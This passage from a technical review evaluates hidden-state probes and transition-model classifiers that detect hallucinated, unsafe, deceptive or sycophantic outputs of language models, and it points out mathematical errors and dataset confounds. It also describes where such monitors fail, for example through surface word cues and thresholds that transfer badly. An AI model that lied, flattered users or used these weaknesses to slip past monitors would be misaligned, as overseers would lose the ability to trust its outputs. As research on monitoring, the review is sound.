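$$S_h - S_c = \sum_k \big[(y_{k+1} + 0.9y_k)^2 - (y_{k+1} - 0.9y_k)^2\big] = 3.6\sum_k y_k\,y_{k+1}.$$

The classifier multiplies each pair of neighbouring values, adds the products, and checks whether the sum is positive. It is 86% accurate with two tokens. For $n$ tokens the error is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-a^2}\,(1+a^2)^{-(n-2)/2}$, which is about 2% for 10 tokens and 0.1% for 20.

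### How high the floor is for real embeddings

For systems with different marginals, Akrout and Wilson bound the distance by

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_c,p_h) \le \tfrac12\big\lVert \Gamma_c^{-1/2}(\Gamma_c-\Gamma_h)\Gamma_c^{-1/2}\big\rVert_F + \tfrac12\,\lVert P(\mu_c-\mu_h)\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}.$$

Here $\Gamma_c$ and $\Gamma_h$ are the covariances of the embeddings without the appended coordinates. The first term is the relative difference between them (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the second term is the distance between the means in units of the spread. A small right-hand side guarantees a high floor.

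As printed, the bound fails when the covariances are very different. In one dimension, with equal means and variances of $\Gamma_c = 1$ and $\Gamma_h = 0.01$, the distance is 0.80, but the right-hand side is 0.495. The proof uses an inequality that may not hold when $\Gamma_h$ is smaller than $\Gamma_c$. In *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean*, Devroye and Mehrabian (2018) proved a bound of the same form that always holds, with a constant of 3/2 instead of 1/2, as noted in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025). The smaller constant is safe when the covariances are close, so the error does not affect the claim that near-identical marginals produce a high floor.

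Real embeddings may not have near-identical marginals, and Akrout and Wilson report no total variation distance for any dataset. Small differences between the classes add up over 500 dimensions. If the variance in each direction differs by 9%, the first term alone reaches 1 and the guaranteed floor is zero.

The evidence is a plot in which Wilson and Akrout compare the two leading directions for 300 correct and hallucinated responses, and the distributions mostly overlap. But classes that overlap in two directions can still be almost perfectly separable in 500. If the classes differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 500 independent directions, a classifier that reads a single token is 54% accurate using one direction and 98.7% accurate using all 500.

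### How the error falls with length

The second theorem concerns the residual score. For correct outputs, the gap $S_h - S_c$ has expected value $(L-1)(\delta^2 + \beta_c)$ after $L$ tokens. The term $\beta_c = 2m_c^\top P^\top P(A_c - A_h)\mu_c$ appears when the noise has a non-zero mean, and it can be negative. The theorem requires $\delta^2 + \beta_c > 0$.

This requirement can fail. Take $y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k + \xi_k$ with noise of mean 1 and variance 0.75, so that $y$ has mean 2 and variance 1. Predicting with the true coefficient, 0.5, gives a mean squared error of 1.75, because the prediction omits the noise mean. Predicting with 0.9 gives only 0.95, because the larger coefficient makes up for the omission. Fitting $A_c$ by least squares avoids the problem on the fitting data, because no other matrix can have a smaller total error on the data from class $c$. However, the fitted $A_c$ is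 then no longer the matrix in the equation.

When the requirement holds, Akrout and Wilson prove a bound on the chance of misclassifying a correct output,

$$\mathbb{P}(\Delta\mathcal{E} < \eta) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-1)(\mu_L-\eta)^2}{C_1V}\right),$$

where $\mu_L$ is the average score of correct outputs, $V$ collects terms for the size of the noise and the state, and $C_1$ is a constant with no stated value. A similar bound covers hallucinated outputs.

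The formula has an extra factor of $L-1$. The appendix shows that $\mu_L$ grows like $\sqrt{L}$, so with a fixed threshold the exponent would grow like $L^2$. That is impossible in the scalar example, where even the best classifier's error falls only like $e^{-0.3L}$. The appendix also shows that the spread of the score stays roughly constant as outputs get longer. Without this factor, the exponent grows in proportion to $L$, which gives the exponential decay that the paper claims.

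A corollary expresses the result as a separability factor, the mean score divided by its standard deviation:

$$S(L) \propto \sqrt{L}\,\frac{\delta^2+\beta_c}{\sigma^2},$$

with $\sigma^2$ the largest noise variance in any direction. The length needed for an error of $\epsilon$ would then be proportional to $(\sigma^4/\delta^4)\log(1/\epsilon)$ for noise of mean zero. But dividing the appendix's own mean by its own standard deviation gives $\sqrt{L}\,\delta/\sigma$ in that case, so the length is proportional to $(\sigma^2/\delta^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$. When $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 100 instead of 10,000. Weak dynamics are therefore much easier to detect than the corollary implies.

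Akrout and Wilson tested the square-root growth on 8,000 hallucinated responses from HaluEval with three embedding models, and the curves fit well. But square-root growth can also arise without dynamics. If every token had an independent score with a slightly positive mean, the total would grow like $L$ and its standard deviation like $\sqrt{L}$, so their ratio would grow like $\sqrt{L}$.

### An average is not a single draw

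In the scalar example, a designer could average 100 tokens instead of using one. The average has mean zero in both classes, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac1n\left[\frac{1+a}{1-a} - \frac{2a(1-a^n)}{n(1-a)^2}\right].$$

For $n = 100$, the variance of the average is 0.172 when $a = 0.9$ and 0.00058 when $a = -0.9$, giving standard deviations of 0.415 and 0.024. The average varies more when $a = 0.9$ because neighbouring values tend to have the same sign and add up, whereas at $a = -0.9$ they tend to have opposite signs and cancel. An average far from zero therefore almost certainly comes from a correct output.

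| Readout of 100 tokens, $a = 0.9$ against $a = -0.9$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One token | 50% |
| Average, "correct" if above 0.05 | 72% |
| Average, "correct" if above 0.05 or below −0.05 | 93% |
| Sum of products of neighbours | over 99.99% |

The average ignores token order, but thresholding its absolute value classifies 93% of outputs correctly. The marginal floor of 50% does not apply because the distribution of an average depends on the joint distribution of all the tokens. The step after pooling has to be nonlinear to get the full benefit. A linear probe's score has an AUROC of exactly 50% here because the average is distributed symmetrically around zero in both classes.

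With the best threshold, the average's accuracy levels off at about 94% as the output gets longer, because both variances shrink like $1/n$ and their ratio approaches a constant. The sum of products keeps improving. Order therefore helps in this example, but it raises accuracy to nearly 100% from 93%, rather than from 50%.

Averaging helps more when the marginals differ slightly. Suppose the token values are $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ in one class and $\mathcal{N}(0.2,1)$ in the other. One token gives 54% accuracy, the average of 100 independent tokens gives 84%, and the average of 400 gives 98%, all without using order. Real tokens are not independent, and this can greatly change the accuracy. With $a = 0.9$ in both classes, 100 tokens are equivalent to about six independent ones, and their average gives only 60%. With $a = -0.9$ in both, the average of 100 tokens gives nearly 100%.

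### Context, drift and future tokens

In the scalar example, a token's vector holds only its own value, whereas causal hidden states also carry context from earlier tokens. Suppose each state instead holds the current and previous values, $h_k = (y_k, y_{k-1})$. The marginal distribution of a state now differs between the classes, because its two entries have a correlation of 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other, and a single state gives 86% accuracy. A readout that multiplies the two entries of each state and sums the products computes $\sum_k y_k y_{k-1}$, which is the transition classifier's score. Shuffling the states doesn't change this score, because it has the sum form that Zaheer and colleagues described.

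*Priors in Time* (2025) projected each token's hidden state onto the space spanned by the states before it and found that this context explains most of the variance. The marginal distribution of hidden states therefore partly reflects the sequences of tokens that led to them, and the floor may be far lower than for vectors that each encode only one token.

The same experiments contradict the assumption of stationarity. In two language models, the number of dimensions the states occupy changes with position in the text, while it stays nearly constant in an artificial stationary signal used for comparison. Akrout and Wilson's $p_c$ and $p_h$ are the distributions of a system that has run long enough to no longer depend on its starting state, but a 50-token answer may still depend heavily on how it began.

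Drift of this kind can improve a static readout. If both scalar systems start at $y_1 = 3$, the values decline slowly towards zero when $a = 0.9$, and alternate in sign while shrinking when $a = -0.9$. The expected averages over 20 tokens are 1.32 and 0.07, and a one-sided threshold at 0.23 gives about 98% accuracy. With the stationary start, the same kind of threshold did far worse even on 100 tokens.

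Some embeddings also contain information about later tokens. Wilson and Akrout ran Llama-3 through a wrapper called LLM2Vec, which removes the causal mask so that every token's embedding depends on the tokens before and after it. (Their table of models lists Llama-3 as a "Dense Causal Decoder".) The vector $y_k$ then includes information about token $k+1$, so predicting $y_{k+1}$ from it is partly copying. Bidirectional embeddings can still be used to classify a finished output, but they don't fit the theory, which describes $y_k$ as a function of the generating model's state at step $k$.

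### Tests on hallucinations

Wilson and Akrout tested the method on three datasets with five embedding models. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) in per cent.

| Embedding model | HaluEval, all lengths | HaluEval, 150 tokens or more | WikiBio | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5 | 80.1 | 92.5 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| F2LLM | 84.5 | 92.1 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
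| Qwen3 | 85.2 | 92.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral | 94.2 | 97.3 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3 (bidirectional) | 99.3 | 99.3 | 65.6 | 68.4 |

The HaluEval test uses 10,000 pairs of a correct and a hallucinated summary, 2,000 of them for fitting. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a hallucination in *HaluEval* as content that conflicts with the source or cannot be verified by factual knowledge. The summaries cover news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, according to *aiXamine* (2025). Wilson and Akrout's method receives the summary but not the article. Its near-perfect accuracy without the article suggests that it is detecting how the false summaries were written rather than whether they are false.

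The way the dataset was made supports this suspicion. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on another hallucination detector, left HaluEval out of its tests because most of its false answers came from asking ChatGPT to hallucinate. In the question-answering part, the false answers were typically much longer than the clean ones. Length could matter here too, because $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ is a difference between totals and tends to grow with the number of tokens. Wilson and Akrout do not report how well length alone separates the summaries.

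The results are much weaker on the other two datasets. WikiBio contains 238 biographies written by a language model, with a human label for each of 1,908 sentences. Wilson and Akrout fitted on 206 biographies and tested on 32. They compared their results with those of SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree. For finding inaccurate sentences, the area under the precision-recall curve is 85.3% with Llama-3, 82.0% for SelfCheckGPT and 73.0% for random guessing. For finding accurate sentences, it is 44.2% for SelfCheckGPT and 42.4% for the best embedding.

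FELM covers science, mathematics, reasoning, world knowledge and writing. On this dataset, the method reaches a balanced accuracy of 68.4% with Llama-3, against 67.1% for GPT-4 as a judge, but GPT-4 has the better F1 (48.3% against at most 44.8%). Wilson and Akrout report the method's results at the threshold that maximises each metric. GPT-4's verdicts had no such tuning, so a lead of 1.3 points on 100 test entries is weak evidence that the method is more accurate.

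The improvement with length on HaluEval is large for the small models, but the comparison is between different summaries, not longer and shorter parts of the same ones, so the long summaries may be easier for any classifier.

### Moving the matrices to another embedding

Wilson and Akrout also fitted the matrices on one embedding model and applied them to another. On HaluEval, the 20 cross-model combinations averaged 53.8%, ranging from 49.4% to 63.0%. The best result came from fitting on Qwen3 and testing on F2LLM, while the reverse gave 50.5%.

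Akrout and Wilson explain this with a third theorem. They assume that the second embedding is roughly a linear transformation of the first, $y^{(2)} = Ty^{(1)} + r$, with an average squared remainder of at most $\chi^2$. The discriminability after transfer is then at least

$$\sigma_{\min}^2(T)\,\delta^2 - C_2\chi^2\big(\lVert A_c - A_h\rVert^2\lambda_{\max} + \delta^2\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(T)$ is the smallest factor by which $T$ stretches any vector, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the second embedding in any direction. From this they derive a lower bound on accuracy.

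That last step does not follow. Suppose each token has two coordinates, with $A_c = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, -0.9)$ and $A_h = \mathrm{diag}(-0.9, 0.9)$, and the second embedding swaps the coordinates. The swap is exactly linear, so $\chi^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_{\min}(T) = 1$. The discriminability stays at 6.48, so the theorem guarantees near-perfect accuracy for long outputs. But after the swap, correct outputs follow $A_h$ and hallucinated ones follow $A_c$, so the transferred classifier is wrong almost every time. Both papers warn that reordering the coordinates can ruin the predictions. A correct theorem would have to assume that the transformation preserves the transition matrices.

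The empirical check uses the one pair whose results Akrout and Wilson found intriguing. The remainder $\chi^2$ is about 4.8 million from Qwen3 to F2LLM and 8.8 million in the other direction. This matches the order of the two accuracies, but with only two values of each, the orders would match half the time by chance. Akrout and Wilson also suggest another explanation, that the sizes of the dominant directions may follow different power laws in correct and hallucinated text. That would be a difference between marginal distributions, which requires no dynamics.

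### Tests on unsafe outputs

In August 2026, Akrout and colleagues applied the method to safety, with separate pairs of matrices for prompts and responses. Their score adds the squared errors over both texts before taking the square roots. At a threshold of zero, the decision depends on one sum for the prompt plus one for the response. In the refund example, the request and the reply would each contribute a "safe" amount, and nothing in the sum represents the relation between them. Only the embeddings could capture that relation, and only if the model processed the response with the prompt in context. Akrout and colleagues do not describe how they extracted the embeddings.

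Akrout and colleagues say that causal masking explains Llama-3's gains from adding prompts, but Llama-3 had no causal mask in the hallucination study. Their explanation fails unless they changed the set-up.

On the Aegis 2.0 dataset, Llama-3's F1 over all output lengths rises from 72.1% with responses alone to 73.8% with prompts added. It reaches 77.0% for outputs of 150 tokens or more. Akrout and colleagues compare this with 86.8% for a guard model, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, and also quote the guard's average of 80.8% over other benchmarks. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), the original paper, reports the guard's F1 as 86.8% on prompts and 86.6% on responses. The gap on outputs of all lengths is therefore about 13 points, but the official test set has 1,984 samples and Akrout and colleagues used a different one of 12,000.

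Authorship is a possible confound in this dataset. Ghosh and colleagues collected most responses from Mistral-7B, which often complied with harmful requests. To balance the data, they had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals, about 30% of all prompt-response pairs. A classifier can therefore identify many safe responses by recognising Gemma's style.

BeaverTails consists of human-written prompts and responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B. Akrout and colleagues say its violations are only in the responses, but *BeaverTails* (2023) states that annotators labelled question-answer pairs. The results with Qwen3 show that prompts alone carry information about the label. The last row is calculated from the published F1, recall and accuracy, which together determine the proportion of unsafe samples when measured at one threshold. The values imply that about 55% of samples are unsafe over all lengths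 and 67% among the long outputs.

| BeaverTails, Qwen3 | F1, all lengths | F1, 150 tokens or more | Accuracy, all lengths | Accuracy, 150 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 80.0 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 81.4 |
| Prompt only | 73.1 | 83.4 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| Flagging everything | about 71 | about 80 | about 55 | about 67 |

Akrout and colleagues attribute the full method's rise in F1, which is less than seven points, to the richer dynamics of long outputs. But a rule that flags everything gains about nine points over the same range, because a larger share of the long outputs is unsafe. On a smaller dataset of 710 responses with written-out safety reasoning, Llama-3's F1 falls from 83.7% to 44.4% as the minimum length rises, which Akrout and colleagues attribute to the small number of long samples.

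### The missing pooled baseline

None of the three papers tests a pooled classifier on the same embeddings. They compare the residual method with methods that sample several answers, language models used as judges, and trained guards, all of which differ from it in much more than their use of token order. The results therefore can't show how much accuracy the transitions add beyond averaging the embeddings.

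High accuracy doesn't show that the residual classifier uses transitions. Suppose the tokens of every output are independent, with variance 1, and have mean 1 in correct outputs and mean 0 in hallucinated ones. Their order then carries no information. Least squares without an offset still fits different coefficients, 0.5 for the correct class and 0 for the hallucinated class, because in correct outputs half the current token predicts the next one better on average than zero does. The expected value of $S_h - S_c$ is then $+0.5$ per transition for correct outputs and $-0.25$ for hallucinated ones. The classifier therefore separates the classes well on long outputs, and it would do so equally well if the tokens were shuffled.

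Shuffling the embeddings within each test output, while keeping the matrices fixed, would show whether the classifier relies on token order. A linear probe on the average embedding has only 501 parameters, far too few for a fair comparison with matrices that each have more than 250,000 entries, given 500 directions and the appended polynomials. Adding the average products of pairs of directions within a token would give an order-blind probe about 125,000 more features, and it could then detect differences in covariance that the linear probe misses.

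## Signals spread over the whole output

A probe that ignores token order is most likely to work when nearly every token carries a little evidence of the same property. For example, a reply that helps a user commit fraud may mention accounts, names and payments throughout, although each of these words also appears in harmless replies. Averaging over the tokens combines this weak evidence and partly cancels the noise in individual tokens.

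### How averaging reduces noise

Suppose a linear probe gives each token a score $s_t = m_y + \varepsilon_t$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean scores in unsafe and safe outputs, $d = m_1 - m_0$ is the gap between them, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise in different tokens is independent, the average over $n$ tokens keeps the gap $d$, but its noise shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, is then

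$$D_n = \frac{d}{\sigma/\sqrt n} = \sqrt n\,\frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Quadrupling the number of tokens doubles the separation $D_n$. The difference between two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so for normally distributed noise the AUROC is $\Phi(D_n/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Under these assumptions no other readout of the scores can do better. The best possible classifier compares how likely the scores are under each class, and the logarithm of that ratio is

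$$\sum_t \frac{(s_t-m_0)^2-(s_t-m_1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{nd}{\sigma^2}\left(\bar s - \frac{m_0+m_1}{2}\right).$$

The scores enter only through their average $\bar s$, so a recurrent network could at best match this rule.

When some tokens carry more evidence than others, the best readout is a weighted average, with weights proportional to $d_t/\sigma_t^2$, the gap at token $t$ divided by its noise variance. For 100 tokens with $\sigma = 1$, where half have a gap of 0.4 and half have none, the plain average reaches an AUROC of 92%, and an average over the informative half reaches 98%. This gain comes from weighting the tokens rather than from using their order, and attention pooling can learn such weights if the informative tokens can be identified from the hidden states.

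Positive correlation between neighbouring tokens reduces the benefit, as in the earlier scalar example, but on long outputs the separation still grows as the square root of length. If every pair of tokens shares a correlation $\rho$, however, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

and the separation can never exceed $d/(\sigma\sqrt\rho)$, however long the output is. The table gives the AUROC of the average for a gap of $0.2\sigma$.

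| Noise in the token scores | 1 token | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56% | 92% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, fading with distance | 56% | 63% | 74% | 93% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between every pair | 56% | 72% | 73% | 74% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes 2,000 tokens no more informative than 20 independent ones. Such noise arises when something about the whole output shifts all its scores together. If the probe's direction also responds to medical vocabulary, every token in a harmless answer about dosages scores slightly too high, and a longer answer only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Correcting this requires a better direction $w$, learned from training data that include harmless medical answers. A transition model or a recurrent network trained without such answers would have the same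 problem.

Averaging does badly when only a few tokens carry evidence, however long the output is. With $k$ informative tokens out of $n$, the gap in the average is $kd/n$ and the separation is $kd/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, which falls as $n$ grows.

### Topic, register and intent

Topic is the most obvious candidate for a signal spread over the whole text, since an article about football uses football words throughout. EleutherAI compared probes on eleven text classification datasets, including news categories and banking queries, using hidden states from two small Gemma models. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on these datasets, but last-token probes generally did better on a second group, Neurons In A Haystack. Both groups consist of existing texts rather than model outputs. EleutherAI published scatter plots without error bars, so the comparison supports a general tendency across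 datasets but not a precise estimate of the difference.

Attention probes with eight heads, meaning eight separately learned sets of weights, mostly beat the mean probes on the first group, while results with one head were mixed. Part of the difference comes from training, since mean probes did better with the L-BFGS optimiser than with AdamW. The eight-head probes always beat the AdamW mean probes but only mostly beat the L-BFGS ones. The attention probes also contain the position term described earlier, and EleutherAI reports no version without it, so a gain from order can't be separated from a gain from better weighting. On the second group, eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. This attention probe includes a last-token probe as a special case, but training doesn't necessarily find it.

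Register, the formality or emotional tone of a text, should also leave traces throughout. The closest test is sentiment classification. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that direct pooling classified 94.1% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 95.2% for their largest self-attention probe. On SST-2, which consists of short snippets, the figures were 92.3% and 95.4%. The gap is smaller on the longer texts, as expected from the square-root argument, though the two datasets differ in more than length. On a third dataset, where the task is to identify one of several emotions, pooling reached only 69.2% and self-attention 87.7%. Pooling may lose the information that distinguishes fear from surprise even when it keeps enough to distinguish positive from negative.

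The clearest evidence for intent comes from deception. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using 306 true facts. In each pair of training examples, the assistant begins to state the same fact, but the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) calls it honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probes read only the assistant's words, a median of six tokens. Bajwa and Poesio found the direction $w$ both by logistic regression and by subtracting the average state of one class from that of the other.

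They then tested the probes on AI Liar, a set of 27 scenarios in which the honest and deceptive versions contain exactly the same question and answer. Only the system prompt makes the answer a lie, so a classifier that receives just the text of the answer must score 50%. All five probes except logistic regression on the last token exceeded an AUROC of 95%, and the difference-of-means probe with mean pooling did best at 99.2%. With 27 examples per class, an AUROC of 95% has a standard error of about three points by a standard approximation, so the order of the top four is uncertain. But the answer's hidden states clearly contain information from the context that its words do not.

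That could be an intention to deceive, or it could be a trace of what the system prompt said. In a second test, Roleplaying, the two versions share the prompt and differ in the answer. The best probe on that test, logistic regression with mean pooling, reached only 70.6%.

A probe on a larger model did much better on the same set. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B with the same kind of honest and deceptive pairs. They averaged the probe's scores across tokens, and Bajwa and Poesio report that this gave an AUROC of 96.4% on Roleplaying. Averaging can therefore work well for detecting deception, but this result doesn't show that another pooling rule would have done worse.

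### Comparing pooling rules

Four studies show the gaps between rules in more detail. They differ in what their probes take as input. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four probes on complete answers written by Qwen2.5-32B.

| Study and task | Text that the probes read | Length |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, high stakes | Whole prompts, conversations or medical documents | Up to 4,000 tokens |
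| Bajwa and Poesio, high stakes | User's message in training, all turns in the test | Median of 58 tokens in training |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | Assistant's reply only | 12 and 14 tokens in the published example pair |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro, toxicity | User's prompt only | Capped at 512 tokens in the speed test |
| Guan and colleagues, harmful answers | Prompt and answer | Capped at 1,536 tokens |

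None of the studies includes a recurrent, convolutional or transition model. The only readouts sensitive to order are the last token and, in two studies, the maximum of rolling means.

### High-stakes conversations and short replies

McKenzie and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on synthetic messages, mostly between 20 and 200 words, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar scores, while the last-token probe did consistently badly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 95%, but softmax scored slightly higher than attention's 91.6% on the test data. Because their ranking reversed, these results are weak evidence that either is better. The error bars come from three training runs with different random seeds, so they leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test texts.

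McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The maximum of token scores and the maximum of rolling means scored close to the best methods on one dataset, MTS Dialog, which contains medical dialogues. They suggest that specific words may decide the label in that dataset. MTS Dialog is also the smallest of the six datasets.

The mean probe performed best when McKenzie and colleagues trained on few examples, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more data. This fits the weighting argument, since an attention probe has to learn both what the evidence is and where it appears.

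Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of this experiment on a smaller model and tested it on 2,984 conversations from one of the same datasets, Anthropic-HH.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean | 77.4% |
| Logistic regression, attention | 75.5% |
| Difference of means, mean | 73.7% |
| The two last-token probes | 68.7% and 68.6% |

With about 1,500 conversations per class, the 95% interval around each figure is roughly ±1.7 points. The mean's nine-point advantage over the last token is much larger than this uncertainty, while its two-point advantage over attention is about the same size. Comparing the methods on the same conversations could be more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

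The choice of which tokens to pool can matter as much as the pooling rule. Chat models surround each message with fixed formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in Bajwa and Poesio's training examples. Bajwa and Poesio removed these tokens because they are the same in both classes and weakened the pooled signal. If formatting tokens carried no evidence and as much noise as words, keeping them would multiply the separation in the independent-noise model by $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69. In a causal language model, though, they may well carry some evidence from the message before them.

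The attention probe scored 75.5% on Anthropic-HH, while McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 96% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the likely reason, but other differences probably contributed too. When McKenzie and colleagues moved their probe from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion one, its average over the six datasets fell only from 91.6% to 88.7%. Bajwa and Poesio also trained on 3,000 examples instead of about 8,000 and excluded the formatting tokens.

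The sycophancy experiment gives the opposite ranking. A user who claims to be a professor states a false belief, and the assistant either endorses it or gives the true answer. For example, the assistant either agrees that Bishkek is in Germany or says that it is in Kyrgyzstan. The replies share nearly all their words and differ at the end. On mathematical claims, which the training data did not include, the difference-of-means probe on the last token scored highest at 87.9%, and the two mean-pooled probes came last. The attention probe remained competitive, and in one published example it gave 38% of its weight to the word that repeats the user's answer. Averaging had helped the same estimators on conversations, but it hurt them here because most of the averaged tokens held no evidence.

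### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

Meyoyan and Del Corro report the widest gaps. The table gives F1 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, for three language models.

| Readout | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.9 | 73.2 ± 0.5 |
| Learned weights | 80.5 ± 1.2 | 79.2 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.6 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 83.8 ± 0.9 |

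The gap between direct pooling and self-attention is 9 to 11 points, far more than the quoted errors. The gap between direct pooling and learned weights is less convincing for GPT-OSS-20B, at only two points, than for two of the other models, at about seven. On WildGuardMix, a larger set of harmful and harmless requests, direct pooling with the Llama model reached 82.8 and self-attention 88.6. Pooling fell further behind when Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 53.3 for pooling, 64.8 for learned weights and 72.9 for self-attention.

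None of these readouts can use the order of the states within a layer, as their formulas show, so order can't explain the performance gap between them. Better token weighting can't explain all of it either. Meyoyan and Del Corro apply the same pooling rule twice, first across the tokens in each layer and then across layers, so their pooling baseline treats the input layer the same as the layers where toxicity is easiest to detect. The learned-weights probe can favour useful layers, and on ToxicChat it did, putting most of its weight for toxic prompts on layers 17 to 28. A baseline that pools tokens at one well-chosen layer, as McKenzie and colleagues did, might close much of the gap. The probes also differ in size by a factor of about 10,000.

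Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same layer for all four probes, but they trained the probes unequally. They trained the mean and last-token probes for up to 200 passes through the training data and kept the best version of each, whereas they trained the rolling and attention probes for one pass at a lower learning rate. They trained all four on 20,000 labelled prompt-answer pairs. The test answers came from two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One kind asks the model to play an unscrupulous character, and the other discourages it from refusing.

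| AUROC on answers written by | Mean | Last token | Rolling, 16 tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the probed model | 98.2% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.4% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers | 78.4% | 78.3% | 88.7% | 72.2% |

The scores have no error bars. For the first row, with 346 harmful and 483 safe answers, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about ±1.0 point for the mean and ±1.4 for attention. The mean's lead over the last token and the rolling window is therefore uncertain, and its lead over attention is borderline at this sample size. The unequal training could also explain the ranking.

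In the other two rows, Guan and colleagues ran the finished texts of other models through Qwen2.5-32B and read its hidden states. Here the rolling window leads the mean by 12 and 10 points, which is too much to be sampling error. One possible reason is that text from a weaker model scores a little differently at every token, a shift that averaging preserves. This would change the AUROC within a row only if the shift varied from answer to answer. Dilution is another possibility, especially for the reasoning model, because its hidden chain of thought was part of the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the best rule on a model's own answers may be the worst choice, or close to it, on another model's.

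Thresholds transferred badly even in the first row. Guan and colleagues chose the mean probe's threshold to flag 5% of safe answers, but the probe flagged 19% of safe answers in the test set. The rolling probe flagged 12%. They had only 51 safe answers for calibration, so each threshold depended on just two or three of them.

### Surface cues

A high score on a diffuse signal may mean only that a probe counts words. For vectors without context this is literally true. If $e_v$ is the vector of vocabulary item $v$, and $f_v$ is the share of the text's tokens that are $v$, then

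$$w^\top \bar e = \frac1n\sum_t w^\top e_{x[t]} = \sum_v f_v\,(w^\top e_v).$$

With static representations, the linear mean probe is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Hidden states also contain context, but they keep a lot of information about the current token, and a probe trained on them will use that information whenever it helps predict the label.

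*False Sense of Security* (2025) makes this objection to probes that detect malicious prompts. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences performed comparably to the probes, and the probes did poorly on data from new sources. The argument needs both findings, because the first shows only that short word sequences are enough to classify the original data about as well as the probes do. The drop on new data suggests that the probes relied on those sequences too.

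McKenzie and colleagues had this problem while building their training set. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words. They changed the procedure and removed messages dominated by such words. A bag-of-words classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" were among the best predictors of high stakes, and "delightful" and "whiskers" of low stakes.

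However, their probe clearly learned more than this. McKenzie and colleagues also trained the best word-based classifier they could find, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and it did much worse than the attention probe on the six external datasets. They then trained attention probes on messages of one tone, language, length or style and tested them on others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, so the probe did not rely on register.

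Individual words could still cause the probe to misclassify a prompt. It classified a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. It also failed on prompts that argued for "responsible money laundering". In another example, the word "jammer" received a high score for stakes, but the learned attention weights gave it little influence and favoured "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

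A probe could score well on the sycophancy data by ignoring the truth and detecting only whether the reply agrees with the user. Every sycophantic reply agrees, and so do 29% of the candid ones in training, because the user was right. Such a probe would rank 71% of the pairs correctly and tie on the remaining 29%, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 85.5\%$. Bajwa and Poesio report 97.6% for their best probe on familiar subjects, so it must separate sycophantic from candid agreement to some extent. On mathematics the best score is 87.9%, only slightly above the shortcut's score if the proportions are the same there. Bajwa and Poesio warn that the scores may partly measure agreement with the user, and say that a separate test on sycophantic and genuine agreement would be necessary.

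Guan and colleagues ran a test that removes the prompt as a cue. They used the reasoning model to generate several answers to each prompt, then tested whether a monitor could rank the harmful answers above the safe ones before the final answer appeared. Classifiers that received only the prompt were near chance. The rolling probe reached 69.6% from the hidden states of the prompt and the chain of thought, well below its 88.7% on complete exchanges. The probe also couldn't read the final answer in this test, so the drop isn't all due to removing the prompt cue. A text classifier that read the same chain of thought did as well or better, so this experiment provides no evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

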